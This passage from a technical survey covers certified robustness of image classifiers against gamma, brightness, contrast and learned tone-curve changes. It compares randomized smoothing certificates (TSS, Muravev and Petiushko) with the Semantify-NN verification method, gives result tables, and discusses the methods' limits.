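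| Setting | Certified range | Runs of f per picture | Error probability | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.154 to 2.44 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 81% |
| 8-bit | 0.71 to 1.33 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 13% |
| 8-bit | 0.71 to 1.33 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 8-bit | 0.86 to 1.15 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 18% |
| 8-bit | 0.86 to 1.15 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 33% |

Certified accuracy falls steeply even though the ranges are much narrower, partly because the number of exponents is small. Even forty unanimous votes give a lower bound of only 0.84, and the correction of 0.111 in the fourth step reduces it to 0.73. The correction is this large mostly because E covers only 90% of cases. The resulting range, 0.67 to 1.38, is barely wider than the target of 0.71 to 1.33, so a single dissenting vote could prevent certification.

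These are distributional guarantees. Muravev and Petiushko measured the rounding errors in advance on training pictures, so the result holds for typical pictures from the same source. An individual guarantee would need a limit on the error for each incoming picture. Fischer and colleagues obtain such a limit for rotations by computing a set containing every original that could have produced the received picture. This method is slow and gives looser limits.

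A developer who already has a test picture can run an ordinary classifier on each of the roughly 21,700 distinct 8-bit files that exponents between 0.5 and 2 produce. This gives an exact answer with fewer runs than a vote with 100,000 copies. This method cannot protect a picture that arrives already altered, because the defender does not have the original.

### Guarantee and actual robustness

Muravev and Petiushko's scan showed that the vote itself adds little protection beyond training on gamma-corrected pictures. They conclude that smoothing adds running time to provide the guarantee and "does not significantly impact the actual robustness" of the underlying network. Someone who only wants fewer errors under gamma changes can train on such changes and run the network once per picture, since the other 999 runs are needed only for the guarantee.

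### Certificates for brightness and contrast

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certified a wide set of transformations by smoothing, including brightness and contrast. They write the combined change as e^k · (x + b), where b shifts the brightness and e^k is the contrast factor. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂).

The result is again a change of brightness and contrast, but the parameters do not simply add up. The attacker's contrast change k₁ rescales the defender's random brightness shift b₂. Li and colleagues therefore work in two steps. They first compute how far the leading label's vote share could fall if the random brightness shifts had this different spread. They then apply the Gaussian certificate with the lower share, p̃. If the random values of k and b have standard deviations σ and τ, the label is safe when

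√((k/σ)² + (b·e^k/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

With both standard deviations at 0.4, a brightness shift of 0.4 alone is safe if the leading label has at least 84.1% of the votes. Also multiplying the shifted image by 0.6 raises the requirement to about 99.7%.

The table gives the results on 500 images from each test set. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that searched for harmful parameters.

| Test set | Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network, attacked | Undefended network, attacked |
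|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness ±0.5 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±0.4 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| MNIST | Brightness ±0.5, contrast ±50% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

The certificates for brightness alone are nearly tight, since the smoothed network misclassified almost all the uncertified pictures under attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, 13.0% of pictures were uncertified, and the network misclassified 12.6% of all pictures under attack. For brightness and contrast together on ImageNet, the gap between these two percentages is seven percentage points.

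However, these results do not account for clipping. Adding 0.4 to a pixel of 0.9 gives 1.3, which no image file can store, and Li and colleagues pass such values to the network unchanged. The certificate therefore does not cover the clipped image that an attacker would deliver. The undefended networks may also have failed partly because they had never received values outside the range from 0 to 1. Muravev and Petiushko point out that gamma correction has the advantage of keeping values within that range.

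### Verification without a vote

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, include clipping. Their method, Semantify-NN, certifies an ordinary network and involves no random error. It adds a layer in front of the network that computes the altered picture from the attack's parameters. For brightness b and contrast c, this layer is

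x′ = ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

The difference equals (1 + c)·x + b, clipped to [0, 1]. With the picture fixed, the extended network has only two inputs, b and c. Existing verification software then computes linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's output. If the correct label's score stays above the rival's for every allowed b and c, no allowed change can alter the label.

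These bounds become loose over wide ranges, so Mohapatra and colleagues split the range into short intervals and certify each one. They published exact results for lightness, which on a grey picture is the same as a clipped brightness shift. The table gives the average shift they could certify for 200 pictures, and the average smallest shift at which a grid search found an error. They tested each picture against one randomly chosen wrong label.

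| Network | Separate bounds for each pixel | Added layer | Added layer and splitting | Smallest harmful shift found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

The first column shows the results when the verifier treats pixel changes as independent, even though all pixels change together. It then has to allow for every combination of separate changes and can certify almost nothing.

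Mohapatra and colleagues did not test gamma, but their method would apply to it. For a fixed pixel value x, the output x^γ is a smooth convex function of γ, so the straight line between its end points bounds it from above and a tangent bounds it from below. For a pixel of 0.37, the upper line is at most about 7 intensity levels too high when the exponent ranges from 1 to 2, and at most about a tenth of a level too high when it ranges from 1 to 1.1.

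Network size limits this approach. The CIFAR-10 networks in these tests were only 60% to 70% accurate on unaltered pictures, and Li and colleagues found that none of the comparable methods could handle ImageNet. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes the approach's bounds as often "loose or uninformative". Smoothing avoids the size limit because it uses only the network's outputs.

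### Arbitrary tone curves

None of these methods shows that a classifier is safe against an arbitrary learned tone curve, such as those of SPT, AdvCF and ALA. Muravev and Petiushko prove a second theorem for several exponents at once. It could cover a separate gamma exponent for each colour channel, but every channel's curve would still be a power function. Their second layer of noise tolerates small departures from a gamma curve, of about one level per pixel value on CIFAR-10, but the four-segment AdvCF curve described earlier differs from the similar gamma curve by about 6 levels at an intensity of 0.125.

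Smoothing directly over the parameters of a learned curve does not meet the first requirement, because applying one such curve after another does not always produce a curve of the same kind. For example, if a curve with two segments of equal width lowers 0.5 to 0.3, applying it twice produces a curve that bends at both 0.5 and 0.64, but a curve with two segments of equal width can bend only at 0.5.

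A verifier could in principle handle AdvCF, since each output pixel is a weighted sum of the normalised parameters. But splitting the range of each of the usual 192 parameters in two would give 2¹⁹² cases.

Two other methods cover a wider range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) uses a surrogate network to certify transformations that cannot be composed into a single one of the same type. Its guarantee for a tone curve would depend on how closely the surrogate matched the real edit. *CC-Cert* (2021) accepts any transformation with parameters but bounds only the probability that randomly drawn parameters change the prediction, so it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for parameters that do. AdvCF's random curves, for instance, succeeded far less often than its optimised ones, so a classifier could do well on random curves and still fail on an optimised one.

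There appear to be no certificates from 2025 or 2026 for gamma or for learned tone curves. Recent verification work has focused on geometric changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of viewpoint, and the 2025 paper on visual controllers models intensity changes only as a contrast factor and a brightness shift.
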